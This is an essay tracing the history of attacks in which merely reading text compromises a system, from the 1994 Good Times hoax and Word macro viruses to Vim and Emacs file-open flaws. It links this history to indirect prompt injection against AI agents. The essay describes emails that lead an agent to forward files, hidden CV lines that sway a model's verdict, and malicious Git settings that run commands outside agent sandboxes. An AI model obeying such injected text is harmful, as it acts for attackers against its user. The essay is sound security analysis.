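# When Reading Text Becomes Enough to Compromise a System

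## What it means for a computer to read a message

Computer security has long relied on the difference between reading and running. A computer running a program carries out its steps, so a hostile program can delete files or send them to a stranger, but displaying a letter doesn't make anything in the letter happen. Security authorities relied on this difference in the 1990s when they assured the public that the Good Times virus, which supposedly struck anyone who read a certain email, was a hoax.

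The difference was never as clear as the advice suggested, since some documents have contained programs for decades. AI agents blur it further. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can send mail, run commands or change files. Its instructions and the mail it processes are both in ordinary prose, and much of that mail is untrusted text, meaning text by people who have no authority to direct the system. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when untrusted text that the system should only have processed changes what the system does.

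### Instructions, data and interpreters

An instruction is something a system carries out, while data is something it only stores, displays or processes. Whether a given text is one or the other depends on the software that receives it. For example, a file in PostScript, Adobe's language for describing printed pages, consists of ordinary typed characters. A text editor treats those characters as data and displays lines of slightly odd English, but a component inside a printer carries them out as instructions and puts marks on paper.

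That component is an interpreter. *Security Implications Of Active Content* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 2000), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an interpreter as a program that processes a script or similar expression and carries out the requested action. The term extends fairly naturally to any component that turns its input into actions, such as the engine in a word processor that runs macros (small programs stored inside documents), the script engine in a web browser, or an AI agent.

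The harm an interpreter can do depends on its privilege, meaning what the surrounding system lets it read and do. PostScript, for example, has commands that delete and rename files. In *Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions (MIME) Part Two*, the standard that lets email carry more than plain text, Freed and Borenstein (1996) still thought it usually safe to send PostScript to a printer, where there is little to damage. They discouraged developers from sending PostScript from a message to a general-purpose interpreter on the recipient's computer, where it could delete files. But low privilege protects only partially. Jansen and Karygiannis recall a PostScript document that set a password in a printer's permanent memory. The printer then rejected every document without that password, and its owner had to replace hardware.

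A decoder is software that turns a file's bytes into a picture, a sound or a page. A picture decoder isn't designed to follow instructions, so an attacker can use one to break into a system only when a malformed file triggers a programming error.

Early computers kept instructions and data well apart, and some stored them in separate banks of memory. In NIST's *Guidelines on Active Content and Mobile Code*, Jansen, Winograd and Scarfone (2008) describe how this separation eroded as developers put interpreters into spreadsheets, databases, word processors and browsers. By 2008, they write, most data files contained some instructions to help present or use the data. Engineers can sometimes restore the separation. In an SQL injection attack, someone types characters into a web form that the database behind it treats as part of a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by ensuring that the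 database engine never interprets the typed value as an instruction.

### From arrival to display

By the time someone has opened an email, several pieces of software have handled it, and each could have acted on its contents.

A computer must first receive a message. *Internet Mail Architecture* (Crocker, 2009) explains that, since the first standard design for networked email, the service that transfers messages has been separate from the program in which the user reads them. The transfer service uses the addresses and carries the body without interpreting it.

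The mail program then decodes the message. Under the MIME standard, a label on each part names its type, such as text, image, audio, video or "application", a catch-all for material that some other program must process. The label determines which software gets the bytes. Freed and Borenstein advised that a mail program could reasonably show the user a kind of text it did not recognise, but not the raw bytes of an unfamiliar image. It could pass such an image to a general-purpose viewer, but they cautioned that the mail program would then inherit the security problems of the most dangerous format the viewer supported.

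A program can display some messages with almost no processing. Plain text, as the standard defines it, contains no formatting commands or processing directives, and the program shows it "as-is". A formatted message takes more processing because the program must interpret codes for headings, links and images before it can display anything.

Automatic processing is anything software does with a message without a person asking for that step, such as filing it in a folder, scanning it or drawing a preview. In 1996, Freed and Borenstein imagined more ambitious uses, such as a scheduling program that would take proposed meeting dates from an email, discuss them with the user and send further material in reply. They also mentioned languages for "active" messages, containing programs that would run automatically on the recipient's machine, and flagged these as a security problem. Because automatic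 processing can happen before anyone looks at the screen, some attacks, which security researchers call zero-click attacks, need no action by the victim.

### How an agent reads

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes an agent as having four parts: a language model, a system prompt that states the agent's role, a set of tools, and conventional code that passes material between the model and the tools. Of these, only the language model is new technology.

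The model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces another sequence by repeatedly predicting the next token. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calls the input sequence the context and the limit on its length the "context window", although in everyday usage "context window" can also mean the sequence itself. The paper describes the working cycle of an agent based on the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and reports that most popular agents share this design.

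1. The agent's code assembles a context from the system prompt, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model produces a response to that context.
3. If the response includes a tool call, which is the name of a tool with the details it needs in a fixed format, the code runs the tool.
4. The code adds the tool's result to the context and goes back to step 2.
5. When a response contains no tool call, the code shows it to the user and waits.

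One request can take dozens of rounds. An email enters at step 4 as the result of a call to a mail tool, and from then on it is part of the sequence from which the model predicts. That sequence also contains the user's instructions and the tool descriptions. The software places the tool descriptions in the system message, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*. *Agent-Sentry* therefore sorts an email assistant's tools by who could have written what they return. It treats the contact list and drafts folder as trusted because the mail program manages them, and received messages and attachments as untrusted because they may come from anyone.

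Developers do label the different parts of a context. But David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in December 2025 that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'", with no built-in counterpart to the database's parameterised query (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*).

The model itself does not act on files. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, another guide for developers, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." If a model has no tools, even a hostile message can only lead it to produce text. Actions happen at step 3, when ordinary software treats part of the model's output as a request and carries it out. The interpreter is therefore the whole agent, model and code together, and its privilege is everything its tools can reach. The developer controls that reach. OpenAI's interface, for instance, lets a developer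 restrict the model to a subset of tools, or to none, for a given request. David C's rule for judging the risk is to ask what the worst case would be if the attacker had direct access to the same tools.

### Four outcomes under one name

"Compromise" covers at least four results, which differ in what the attacker gains and in what might have prevented them.

The old advice was meant to stop attackers from running code of their choice on the victim's machine. Such code runs with the privileges of the software that started it. This is usually the most serious result, because the attacker's code can often cause the others.

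A message can disclose data without running any foreign code. Palme (1999), in *MIME Encapsulation of Aggregate Documents, such as HTML (MHTML)*, the standard for sending web pages by email, pointed out that a message may refer to an image on an outside server. The recipient's mail program may then fetch the image, which reveals who is reading. A flaw in Microsoft's Outlook Express exposed the contents of other messages as well. DOVES Project's *Persistent Mail Browser Link*, a vulnerability record from the University of California at Davis, explains that an email could open a browser window with a lasting link back to the mail program. A script in that window could read any message the user later displayed in the preview pane and send it elsewhere. Microsoft said that letting an email open a browser window was "by design" and that the flaw was the lasting link. This incident involved both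 running foreign code and disclosing data, since the attacker used a script to read someone's mail.

An unauthorised action is one that the system performs with its own legitimate functions for somebody who had no right to ask. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an email that demands the forwarding of all files and reaches the model in the same context as the user's request for a summary of the inbox. If the agent forwards them, it has acted as what security engineers call a confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. A virus scanner would find nothing, because there is no virus. (In this example the action also discloses data. Had the email asked for the deletion of the files, it would not.)

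Last, the system may give its user a false answer. David C describes a recruiter who has a model score CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model needs no tools for this attack to work, because the recruiter reads the wrong verdict and acts on it. The text doesn't have to look like an order either. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* treats it as a separate problem when the agent doesn't mistake anything for a command, but someone has slanted the material it must weigh in order to sway its judgement.

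It is not always clear whether an attack belongs in this category. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which the supplier of one of three options attached text to it, steering an assistant built on GPT-5 towards recommending that option. The text altered no facts about the options and gave the assistant no new permissions. Simulated users, played by six language models, chose the supplier's option more often in all 18 combinations of test environment and user model. The average increase was between 33.7 and 77.4 percentage points, depending on the environment. There were no human users, so the size of the effect on real buyers is unknown. Every sentence of the resulting advice could have been true, so "false answer" may be too strong a name for it, but the harm reaches the user in the same way, through misplaced trust in the assistant's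 recommendation.

The following sections state which of the four occurred in each case, because an attack that gives the attacker control of a machine is much more serious than one that produces a false summary.

### One message, three readers

Suppose a colleague sends a one-sentence email asking the recipient to forward the spring budget file to Anna in accounts. The request is in plain English with nothing hidden in it, and the colleague means no harm.

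In 1994 the message arrives at a text terminal, and the mail program copies its characters to the screen. Freed and Borenstein's 1996 standard recorded this practice as the existing default for internet mail. The program responds to some characters by changing the layout. It starts a new line at a line break, and many programs also moved the cursor at a tab character or began a new page at a form feed. But no component responds to the word "forward". Only the person at the keyboard can act on the sentence, by finding the budget and sending it.

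By 1999 the recipient has Outlook Express 5, and the sentence arrives formatted as a small web page. ITPro Today's *Hidden Risks in Email and Newsgroup Messages* (2002) explains that the mail program calls on the Internet Explorer browser, whose parser works through the formatting codes and can start other components as the codes require, including engines for two scripting languages that Windows installs by default. In most cases, previewing the message is enough to run scripts. There are now several interpreters between the message and the screen. Palme's 1999 standard called it "exceedingly dangerous" to execute content from a mail message without careful limits on what it could do.

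Yet the colleague's sentence still triggers no action, just as in 1994. The parser acts on codes and the script engines act on scripts, but both treat an English sentence only as text to lay out on the page. To make a machine act, the colleague would have had to add a script. Even a script could not ordinarily have reached the budget because, as Jansen and Karygiannis note, JavaScript had no means of opening the user's files directly. They add that scripts did escape such limits through flaws in the software.

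In 2026, the recipient asks an agent with access to their mail and files to summarize the morning's messages. The agent's code calls a tool that lists the inbox. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a test inbox in which such a tool returns up to 25 emails at a time with their full text and marks them as read. The request about the budget is now in the agent's context, although no person has opened the message.

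The model's prediction determines what happens next. The response may be a summary which mentions that a colleague would like Anna to have the budget. It may instead be a tool call that searches for the file, followed by another that sends it. If so, the agent's code carries out both calls with the recipient's privileges, and Anna receives an email from the recipient's account. On the two older systems, the English sentence could have had this effect only if a person had acted on it. The system prompt may contain little guidance. *EmailBench* (2026), which tests agents on office email, uses a deliberately minimal prompt of 148 tokens, with instructions to call the sending and deleting tools when a task needs them. The prompt does not mention requests found inside the mail.

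Sending the budget was unauthorised because the recipient had asked the agent only for a summary. If the recipient had told the agent that morning to deal with anything the team asked for, forwarding the file would have been helpful. The message and the resulting tool calls may be identical in both cases, so the email alone cannot show whether sending the budget was a compromise. A developer can have the code stop and ask the user before it sends anything. The inbox in *Lost in Context Compaction* had no such check on deletions. The restraint was the user's instruction to wait for approval, which was itself text in the model's context.

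## What security authorities said about reading email, 1994 to 2001

On 5 December 1994, a warning reached Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws. According to the warning, a virus was spreading by email on America Online (AOL), a US online service, and would erase the hard drive of anyone who read or downloaded a message called "Good Times". Recipients were supposed to forward the warning to all their friends. The person who passed it on to the list was not sure it was authentic but thought it better to be safe. Karyn Pichnarczyk (1994) of the Computer Incident Advisory Capability (CIAC), the US Department of Energy's team for handling computer security incidents, replied that day that the virus was an urban legend and asked people to stop spreading the warning.

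CIAC published a full notice on 6 December, also signed by Pichnarczyk, which Albritton (1994) forwarded to Bugtraq in *"Good Times" is a hoax*. CIAC argued that no known virus could infect a computer merely because someone read a message, since a virus spreads only when some program runs and "Reading a mail message does not execute the mail message." Pichnarczyk acknowledged that people had sent harmful programs as attachments, most notoriously the Christmas Card Trojan on IBM systems in 1987, but the Good Times warning was about reading alone.

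The notice also explained why people found the rumour convincing. Many had seen a message with "Good Times" in its header, deleted it unread, and concluded that they had narrowly escaped a virus. One person received an empty message headed "xxx-1", the name of a similar imaginary virus, and in a panic scanned a PC for the first time in months. The scan found a real virus of a kind that could not have arrived by email, but the person blamed the message and sent out another alert.

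### Text editors that took orders from files

The same week, Bugtraq subscribers discussed a case in which reading a file did make a computer act. Emacs, a programmable text editor popular on Unix systems, looks for settings inside each file it opens and applies them. The feature is a convenience, as Friedman (1994) explained in the thread, *Virus's -- This is an Emacs bomb*. A file can specify its own margins or the command that compiles it, for example. But some settings could contain program code, and a subscriber had posted a sample file that used one as a trap for anyone who opened it.

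Goldberg (1994), writing from the Mitre Corporation in the same thread, recalled that some versions of the editor vi had a feature similar to the one in Emacs. At one site, the system's password file happened to contain an entry that vi interpreted as a command, so the editor scrambled the text whenever an administrator opened the file. This was an accident rather than an attack, and the staff took a while to work out the cause.

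Subscribers disagreed about how much this mattered. Gildea (1994), in *letter bombs*, pointed out that the sample failed in the current version, Emacs 19, which applied harmless settings but by default did not carry out dangerous ones. Bresnahan (1994) asked about the older Emacs 18 and reported that the sample seemed to have worked, but admitted knowing next to nothing about the language it was written in. Users of Emacs 18 could switch the feature off, but Howes (1994) objected that only people who had learned that language would know how: "Only the beginners will be hurt."

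People also read mail in Emacs, and on 6 December Friedman addressed the worry that this was unsafe. The Emacs mail readers did not apply settings that they found in messages, because they took in messages as formatted data and did not open the mail file as an editor would. Friedman distinguished instructions from data, writing, "It doesn't make sense to evaluate variables that are part of a message." Friedman was right about the software of the day, but allowed that very old versions of VM, one of these mail readers, might have lacked the protection. Emacs still contained the interpreter, and reading mail was safe because each mail reader's developers had decided not to pass messages to it.

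### Purdue's two exceptions

CIAC (January 1995) reported in its next newsletter that its notice had drawn an extraordinary amount of mail. Many correspondents believed that "in theory" a mail program with automated services could set off malicious code. CIAC thought this unlikely, because the characters in a message "are displayed, not executed", and said that reading mail with "typical mail agents" would not activate anything harmful. But it described one way displayed text could affect a PC. Many MS-DOS PCs loaded a driver called ANSI.SYS, which responded to control codes in text by changing colours or moving things about on the screen. The driver could also reassign keys, so a hostile text could make an ordinary key run a command that deletes files. The command would run only when the user pressed that key, and the trick did not work in Windows or in most mail programs. A US Defense Department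 notice, *Good Times Virus Hoax*, later repeated this explanation to the department's staff.

The hoax returned in the spring of 1995 in a longer version, with a fabricated warning from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator. According to this version, the virus was so terrifying because "no program needs to be exchanged for a new computer to be infected". CIAC (April 1995) checked with the FCC, confirmed that the warning was false and repeated its earlier position. Another copy, *Internet Virus*, claimed that loading the message into the mail server's "ASCII buffer" started the program.

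On 24 April, the day of CIAC's second denial, Purdue University's computer emergency response team (PCERT) published a more careful one, *"Good Times" Virus Hoax Circulating Again* (1995). PCERT wrote that harmful code has an effect only if it runs as a program or is "passed as instructions to some interpreter program". It added that software that could damage a system "seldom" executed email in either way. The team knew of two general exceptions on widely used systems.

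ANSI.SYS was one of them. The complete text, which Australia's response team reissued two days later in AUSCERT's *"Good Times" Virus HOAX returns* (1995), lists three reasons why ANSI.SYS would never spread a virus. First, the machines that relayed mail between networks would probably alter the control characters needed to reassign a key, disabling them. Second, the code would have to rely on files and locations common to almost every PC, and MS-DOS machines were "seldom so predictable". Third, the user had to press the reassigned key, which "involves more than simply reading a mail message".

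The other exception was mail that launched an outside program. A mail reader that supported MIME might pass part of a message to a PostScript interpreter, which could then change the recipient's files. This required the user's system to start the interpreter automatically when such mail arrived, and the interpreter to permit dangerous operations. PCERT did not consider this a viable way to spread a virus either, but it was the more serious of the two exceptions because the recipient did not have to press a key for the damage to occur.

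PCERT concluded that the chance of a Good Times virus was "effectively nil", but it was referring only to a virus that would spread by email, work on any of several dozen operating systems through any of scores of mail programs, and start as soon as it appeared on the screen. A message that damaged one recipient's files, or that attacked users of only one mail program, would not have contradicted this conclusion. The team also considered, as a very remote possibility, that someone was spreading the rumour to convince people that there was no danger, and would then send out real malicious code under the same name.

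### The flat rule

The claim that reading email was safe appeared in print before the experts' more careful statement, so journalists didn't arrive at it by gradually simplifying that statement. On 13 December, four months before the Purdue advisory, Eugene Koh, a student and AOL manager, told readers of The Harvard Crimson (1994) that it was "impossible" to infect a machine simply by reading email. He reasoned that the contents were text, which the computer just dumped to the screen. His column mentioned MIME, but only as a way of sending files that a user might choose to download.

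The blunt version of the claim was common from then on. In March 1995, Patel (1995) wrote to a mailing list for web developers, "You cannot get a virus from an e-mail message, only from executables". The Abbey office, which published a library conservation newsletter, had passed the Good Times warning on to its readers and then asked for information about it. The Abbey Newsletter's *That "Good Times" Virus is a Hoax, After All* (1995) printed a librarian's answer that such an infection was "technically impossible". In 1997, Baratunde Thurston wrote in The Harvard Crimson that a virus needs an executable file, and that a simple text email is not one and therefore "cannot contain a virus".

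CIAC's wording also became more absolute. In 1995 it said that reading email with typical programs "will not" activate malicious code. In the November 1996 bulletin that Antia (1996) forwarded to a mailing list, this became "can not". Yet elsewhere in the bulletin CIAC called it only "unlikely" that anyone could construct a virus like Good Times, and the list of back issues included its articles on Microsoft Word macro viruses and on vulnerabilities in Java and JavaScript. So the team knew that documents and web pages could carry working code. It was also tired of hoaxes, which now took up much more of its time than real virus incidents.

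Some writers did qualify the claim that reading an email could not infect a computer. The Independent, a British newspaper, had reported Good Times as a real virus and had to retract the story a week later. James, in *A hoax in the post*, quoted a reader as saying that infection by reading was impossible, then described an exception in which a mail program might pass an attached document straight to Word, where a macro could run and delete files. An employee of the antivirus company McAfee wrote in *Re: F. Y. I.* (1995) only that there was "no known mechanism" by which a message could infect and propagate regardless of the operating system and mail program. *The Answer Guy* (1998), a Linux advice column by a former McAfee employee, recommended turning off automatic document viewing, automatic macros, and JavaScript in mail.

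The flat rule was easier to use, and it was better advice for somebody who had just received a chain letter and needed to know whether to forward it, since a list of exceptions might have kept the rumour alive. But the rule discouraged people from thinking about the exceptions. When the subject came up again on Bugtraq in April 1995, Lunde asked subscribers not to discuss how such a virus might be possible, since CIAC's notes already covered the issues. *Virus Hoaxes*, an undated checklist on a George Mason University website, turned the rule into a test. Under this test, a warning was a hoax if it described a virus that infected people who read an email with its name in the subject line.

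These documents are good evidence of what experts and journalists advised, but much poorer evidence of what the public believed. The hoax certainly spread widely. In an email of 7 December 1994 in the archive of The Black Vault, someone who had telephoned CIAC reported hearing that the rumour had circled the globe in less than three days. Jones (1996), in *Good Times Virus Hoax Mini FAQ*, listed AT&T, Citibank, Microsoft, the Defense Department and NASA among the organisations that had "reportedly" fallen for it, and the Daily Bruin (1997), a student newspaper in Los Angeles, recalled a flood of calls to the FCC and CIAC. But none of these writers counted how many people believed the warning, and a person who forwarded it may only have been cautious. Nor did anyone measure how many people accepted the denial. The closest evidence is Jones's statement that others widely quoted CIAC's notice.

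### A principle and a factual premise

The advice had two parts, which the flat rule combined. One was the general principle that text cannot act on a computer unless some component interprets it as instructions and carries them out. Purdue's definition comes close to stating this. The principle is nearly true by definition, and no later attack has refuted it.

The other part was a factual premise, that the programs people used to read mail contained no interpreter that mattered. This was a claim about particular products at a particular time. Checking it required examining those products, and a software company could make it false with its next release. "Reading email is safe" follows only from the principle and the premise together.

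CIAC's statement that reading a message does not execute it was a premise about how mail programs worked, although it sounds like a general principle. CIAC limited the claim to "typical mail agents", which was accurate but of little use to the public, because ordinary users had no way of knowing when a typical mail program had begun to run code. Purdue's wording was more open about this dependence on software, since "seldom" and "to our knowledge" both indicate that new software could make the statement false.

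Purdue also argued that a message exploiting one kind of system wouldn't spread far because people used so many different kinds. That was a sound argument against an epidemic in 1995, but it weakened as more people adopted the same few mail programs, and it never ruled out harm to an individual whose program was vulnerable.

All the exceptions these writers considered involved some kind of code, such as control sequences, PostScript or macros. None of the writers discussed ordinary English, which only people could act on. The warning contained a plain English instruction to forward it, and readers did. In 1995, some of CIAC's correspondents remarked that it behaved like a virus, with people copying it.

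### Withdrawals and qualifications

In July 1998, CIAC had to warn users about a real email threat. Researchers had found that an attachment with an extremely long name could overrun the memory that Microsoft's and Netscape's mail programs set aside for it. An attacker could use this to run commands on the recipient's computer, in some cases before the recipient had opened the message. CIAC called the situation extremely serious, partly because so many people used the vulnerable programs. The flaw lay in how the programs handled a file name and needed no interpreter, so it fell outside Purdue's exceptions. *E-mail buffer overflow virus is a REAL threat!* (Harris, 1998), a mailing-list post, reproduces a San Jose Mercury News article reporting that nobody was thought to have exploited the flaw outside a laboratory. The newspaper also reported that some users thought its story was a mistake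 because it sounded so much like the Good Times hoax.

A reader of Government Computer News asked that August whether "fiction has become fact". In Route Fifty's *SNEAKER* (1998), the columnist still maintained that Good Times had never existed, but advised readers to install the fixes and turn off message previews.

Open retractions of the rule that reading email was safe came in November 1999 with BubbleBoy, an email script that could run without anyone opening an attachment. The computer advice column Data Doctors wrote in *New Dangerous "Bubble Boy" virus found!* (1999) that infection by simply reading a message had not been possible "until now!" More than a year later, in *The Bubbleboy who Cried Wolf*, Rothman accused antivirus companies of exaggerating a virus that had hardly spread. Even so, Rothman's first lesson was never to call anything impossible, because any general rule, including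 the one about reading email, "can be broken given the correct set of circumstances and vulnerabilities".

Others said when the rule stopped being true. Kabay, in *Virus Hoaxes*, a security column from about 2001, said that the Good Times claim had been impossible "at that time" and that Word's macros had made harm through documents possible within a couple of years. Living Internet's *Virus Hoaxes* dated the change to the late 1990s and attributed it to Melissa, a 1999 virus, although Melissa did its damage only after users double-clicked an attachment, as CBS News reported that year. Both accounts slightly overstate the old rule's accuracy. Purdue had described in April 1995 how a message could change files through a PostScript interpreter, so "impossible" was already too strong, even if nobody had reported such an attack.

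The word "impossible" stayed in use after the retractions. Sophos' *Good Times*, the antivirus company's entry on the hoax, still states that "it is impossible for a virus to do what is claimed for Good Times". The company last updated the entry in June 2006.

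## Macros, mail scripts and editor commands that ran on opening

By August 1995, eight months after the first Good Times warning, a virus was spreading in Microsoft Word documents. Its author did not need to find a programming error, because Microsoft had deliberately built a macro interpreter into Word. Over the following decades, attackers and security researchers used interpreters in mail programs, text editors and logging software in similar ways. Some also needed a flaw, but it was usually in the limits developers had placed on an interpreter, unlike the memory errors that attackers exploit in picture and sound decoders.

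### Word documents that carried programs

The Concept virus was a set of macros in WordBasic, the programming language included in Word. Word ran any macro named AutoOpen as soon as someone opened a document containing it. Wells explained in *Concept*, a July 1996 analysis, that the virus used this feature to copy itself into Word's default template. From there it added itself to other documents as the user saved them, so opening and saving documents as usual was enough to spread it. The virus did no deliberate damage, and one of its macros contained only the author's comment that this was enough to prove the point.

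Concept spread quickly, partly because of a mistake by Microsoft. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported in September 1995 that the company had unwittingly put the virus on a CD-ROM for computer manufacturers. Microsoft said at the time that fewer than 0.5 percent of the Word users who called for help had problems with it. By July 1996, Wells believed that Concept was the most common virus in the world, though nobody had studied its effect on large companies.

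The newspaper also quoted Sarah Gordon, a security analyst, who said that "in the past" people would not have caught a virus just by reading email, but that a message with a Word document attached was now suspect. Antivirus researchers had a similar maxim, that viruses do not infect data files. Wells thought the maxim was still technically defensible, because a Word document had a data portion and an executable portion, and a virus written into the data portion would never run. But this distinction did not help people opening a document, who saw one file and had no reason to think of it as a program.

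Antivirus companies struggled with the new format. Krukov (1996), which the trade magazine Virus Bulletin later reprinted as *Throwback Thursday*, compared a Word document's internal structure to a filing system. Microsoft had not documented the format, so researchers had to work it out before a scanner could find the macros. In July 1996, according to Wells, eight of the 24 scanners in a Virus Bulletin test missed Concept on their default settings. Krukov also pointed out that macros did not need the automatic names to run. A macro with the same name as a built-in Word command replaced that command, so it ran when the user chose Open or Save from the menu.

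Krukov also mentioned a virus for AmiPro, a rival word processor, which was less of a threat because people seldom exchanged AmiPro documents. Purdue's response team had seen the variety of people's software as a protection. Word removed that protection, because Concept could run on both Windows and Macintosh, wherever the English-language version of Word's macro language ran.

No other macro virus had become common in Concept's first year, so Wells did not know whether Concept would have successors. By 1998 there were more than 1,000 macro virus variants, according to a count cited in the Melissa virus FAQ from the CERT Coordination Center, a security response team at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC (1999)).

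Melissa arrived by email as a Word document, with a note saying the recipient had asked for it. When someone opened it in Word 97 or Word 2000 with macros enabled, the macro ran immediately. According to CERT/CC (1999), it lowered Word's security settings so that later macros would run without a warning, infected the default template, and mailed a copy to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book the user could read. Concept had spread only when people exchanged documents, whereas Melissa sent itself automatically, in emails bearing the name of someone the recipient probably knew.

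CERT/CC received its first confirmed reports of the Melissa virus on Friday, 26 March 1999. By Monday it had reached more than 100,000 computers. One site counted 32,000 copies in 45 minutes, and some organisations took their mail systems offline. Most of the harm came from the volume of mail, but Melissa could also disclose data, because it sometimes infected one of the victim's own documents and sent that out instead.

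Melissa spread quickly, but it did not contradict the advice about reading email. CERT/CC stated that receiving the message could not affect anyone unless they opened the attachment and allowed macros to run, though it acknowledged that some mail programs might open attachments automatically. CERT/CC knew of no new vulnerability that the virus exploited, and Word was working as Microsoft had designed it.

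### Mail that acted in the preview pane

BubbleBoy, which appeared in November 1999, did contradict the advice. It was a script inside the message, and it could run because Outlook and Outlook Express used Internet Explorer 5 to display formatted mail. According to an alert from Singapore's National Computer Board and SingCERT (1999), Outlook users had to open the message to run the script, but in Outlook Express the preview pane was enough. The script saved a program that ran the next time Windows started. This program changed the computer's registered owner to "BubbleBoy" and mailed the script to every address in Outlook.

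BubbleBoy infected hardly anyone. Someone had emailed it to Network Associates, an antivirus company, and the Singapore authorities reported that it had not left antivirus laboratories. Kaspersky's *BubbleBoy* (1999), an announcement by another antivirus company, described it as the first internet worm able to spread by email without attachments, but said the company knew of no mass infections. Microsoft had already released a patch in August, and a spokesman told Deseret News that anyone who had installed it was safe. Setting Internet Explorer's security level to High also stopped the script. Network Associates still thought the discovery serious enough to notify the FBI. Its spokesman said that BubbleBoy broke the long-standing rule that a person had to open an attachment to become infected.

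Sixteen months later, a flaw in Internet Explorer removed the need for a script in the message. The browser used a table to decide how to handle each part of a message according to its MIME label, and some entries were wrong. According to Microsoft's security bulletin MS01-020 of 29 March, *Incorrect MIME Header Can Cause IE to Execute E-mail Attachment* (2001), an attacker could give a program one of the affected labels, and Internet Explorer would launch it with all the user's permissions while displaying the message. On a web developers' mailing list, zac (2001), in *New MSIE Security hole*, called this the Good Times hoax "come to life".

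CERT/CC's *Certain MIME types can cause Internet Explorer to execute arbitrary code* (2001) confirmed that viewing such a message was sufficient and relayed reports that previewing it was too. The flaw affected any program that used a vulnerable version of Internet Explorer to display mail. CERT/CC also published replies from other companies, which show that whether the same message could take over a computer depended on the mail program. Netscape's mail program always asked before opening an attachment and relied on its labelled type, so it would have tried to display a program labelled as a picture as an image, producing garbage. Mulberry, a smaller mail program, used its makers' own display component, which handled styled text but ran no scripts.

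This time attackers did use the flaw. The Nimda worm exploited it in September 2001, almost six months after Microsoft published a patch, and CERT/CC recorded further exploitation in 2002. Many people had evidently not installed the patch. Some may have tried and given up, because the installer wrongly reported on certain older versions of Internet Explorer that the computer did not need it.

### Settings inside text files

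BubbleBoy and Nimda relied on formatted mail, but plain text could also compromise a system if the right program opened it. The editor features that Bugtraq subscribers argued about in 1994 are still in use. Vim, a successor to vi, checks each file for lines called modelines, which can change settings such as the width of the text. To keep modelines from running commands, Vim's developers restrict which settings they may change and evaluate some expressions in a sandbox, a confined environment that should stop them from affecting the rest of the system.

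These restrictions have failed several times. *CVE-2019-12735*, a record in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in Vim and its offshoot Neovim that let a modeline run operating system commands as soon as the victim opened the file. NVD published the record on 5 June 2019, and its change log shows that Linux suppliers issued their notices at widely different times. NVD added a link to Ubuntu's notice after six days, to Debian's after two weeks and to Red Hat's after about three, but to Gentoo's only in March 2020.

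On 28 March 2026, Hung Nguyen of the security company Calif used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find another way to make Vim run commands when it opened a file. According to Calif, Nguyen's original request was two short sentences telling Claude that such a flaw was rumoured to exist and asking it to find it. Nguyen (2026), in *vim vs emacs vs Claude*, explained that the flaw combined two mistakes. The developers had left one setting off the list of those needing extra protection, and the sandbox let an expression schedule a command to run after Vim had left the sandbox. The attack worked in Vim's default configuration, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-34714*. Vim's maintainer published a fix and an advisory two days after the discovery (Brabandt (2026), in *Vim tabpanel modeline escape affects Vim < 9.2.0272*). The next day, Brabandt (2026), in *Vim modeline bypass via various options affects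 Vim < 9.2.0276*, announced another way around the sandbox.

Nguyen then asked Claude about Emacs, and the result was an attack in which the text file that the victim opens is ordinary. The instructions are in a hidden folder beside it, which holds settings for Git, a program that programmers use to track changes to their files. When the victim opens the file, Emacs calls Git to check the file's status. Git reads the settings, one of which can name a program to run, and runs that program with the victim's privileges.

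The Emacs maintainers declined to fix this because they considered it a problem in Git. They had a point, since Git ran the program because of its own settings. But Emacs had called Git when the user asked only to open a text file. Nguyen proposed that Emacs turn off the dangerous setting whenever it called Git, and tested a one-line change that did so.

The same setting created a security problem for AI agents a few months later. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported that Manifold Security had found eight such flaws in seven programming agents. These agents also run Git in the background to check which files have changed. A malicious project folder could therefore run commands on the programmer's computer, outside the agent's sandbox and without a request for approval. The attack required a complete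 copy of the folder, such as one from an archive, because Git's ordinary method of copying a project omits the dangerous settings.

These attacks did not depend on how a language model reads. In the agent goose, the command ran before the program had contacted the model, and Manifold wrote that the vulnerability was "not in the model, or in anything new". The developers of goose, Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex released fixes, but on 1 September three other agents still ran such commands, as did Claude Code through a second path. In November 2025, Anthropic had stopped Claude Code from calling Git before the user approved a folder, but Manifold found that the old behaviour had returned in a version from the following June.

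In August 2026, Sam James (2026), in *GNU Emacs vulnerability upon opening arbitrary file*, passed on a report of another Emacs flaw, which let a file run code when someone opened it in any version from 28.1 onwards. A day later, Whitton (2026), in *Emacs zero-click local command execution via TRAMP*, announced one that GitHub's security researchers had found. A subscriber to the same mailing list, writing as Ian, asked when users would receive the fix, since Emacs has no separate security releases. James had a partial answer for the flaw he had reported, since Gentoo's developers had adapted its fix for versions as old as 28.2. Demi Marie Obenour recommended turning off the settings that Emacs reads from files, and thought language models might soon find many more such flaws.

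None of these reports from 2026 describes an attack on an actual victim. They describe flaws that researchers found and demonstrated.

### A string in a log

Unlike the editor cases, Log4Shell did not require anyone to open a file. It was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that Java programs use to record their activity. Much of what they record comes from outsiders, such as the name a visitor types into a login form, and recording a name should be one of the safest things a computer can do with it.

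But in July 2013 the volunteers who maintain Log4j accepted a contributor's feature that let text in the log trigger requests for data from a directory server, an online service that looks up information by name. Log4j made these requests even when the triggering text was in a message it was recording. According to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), anyone who could influence the text of a log message could make Log4j fetch code from a server of their choosing and run it.

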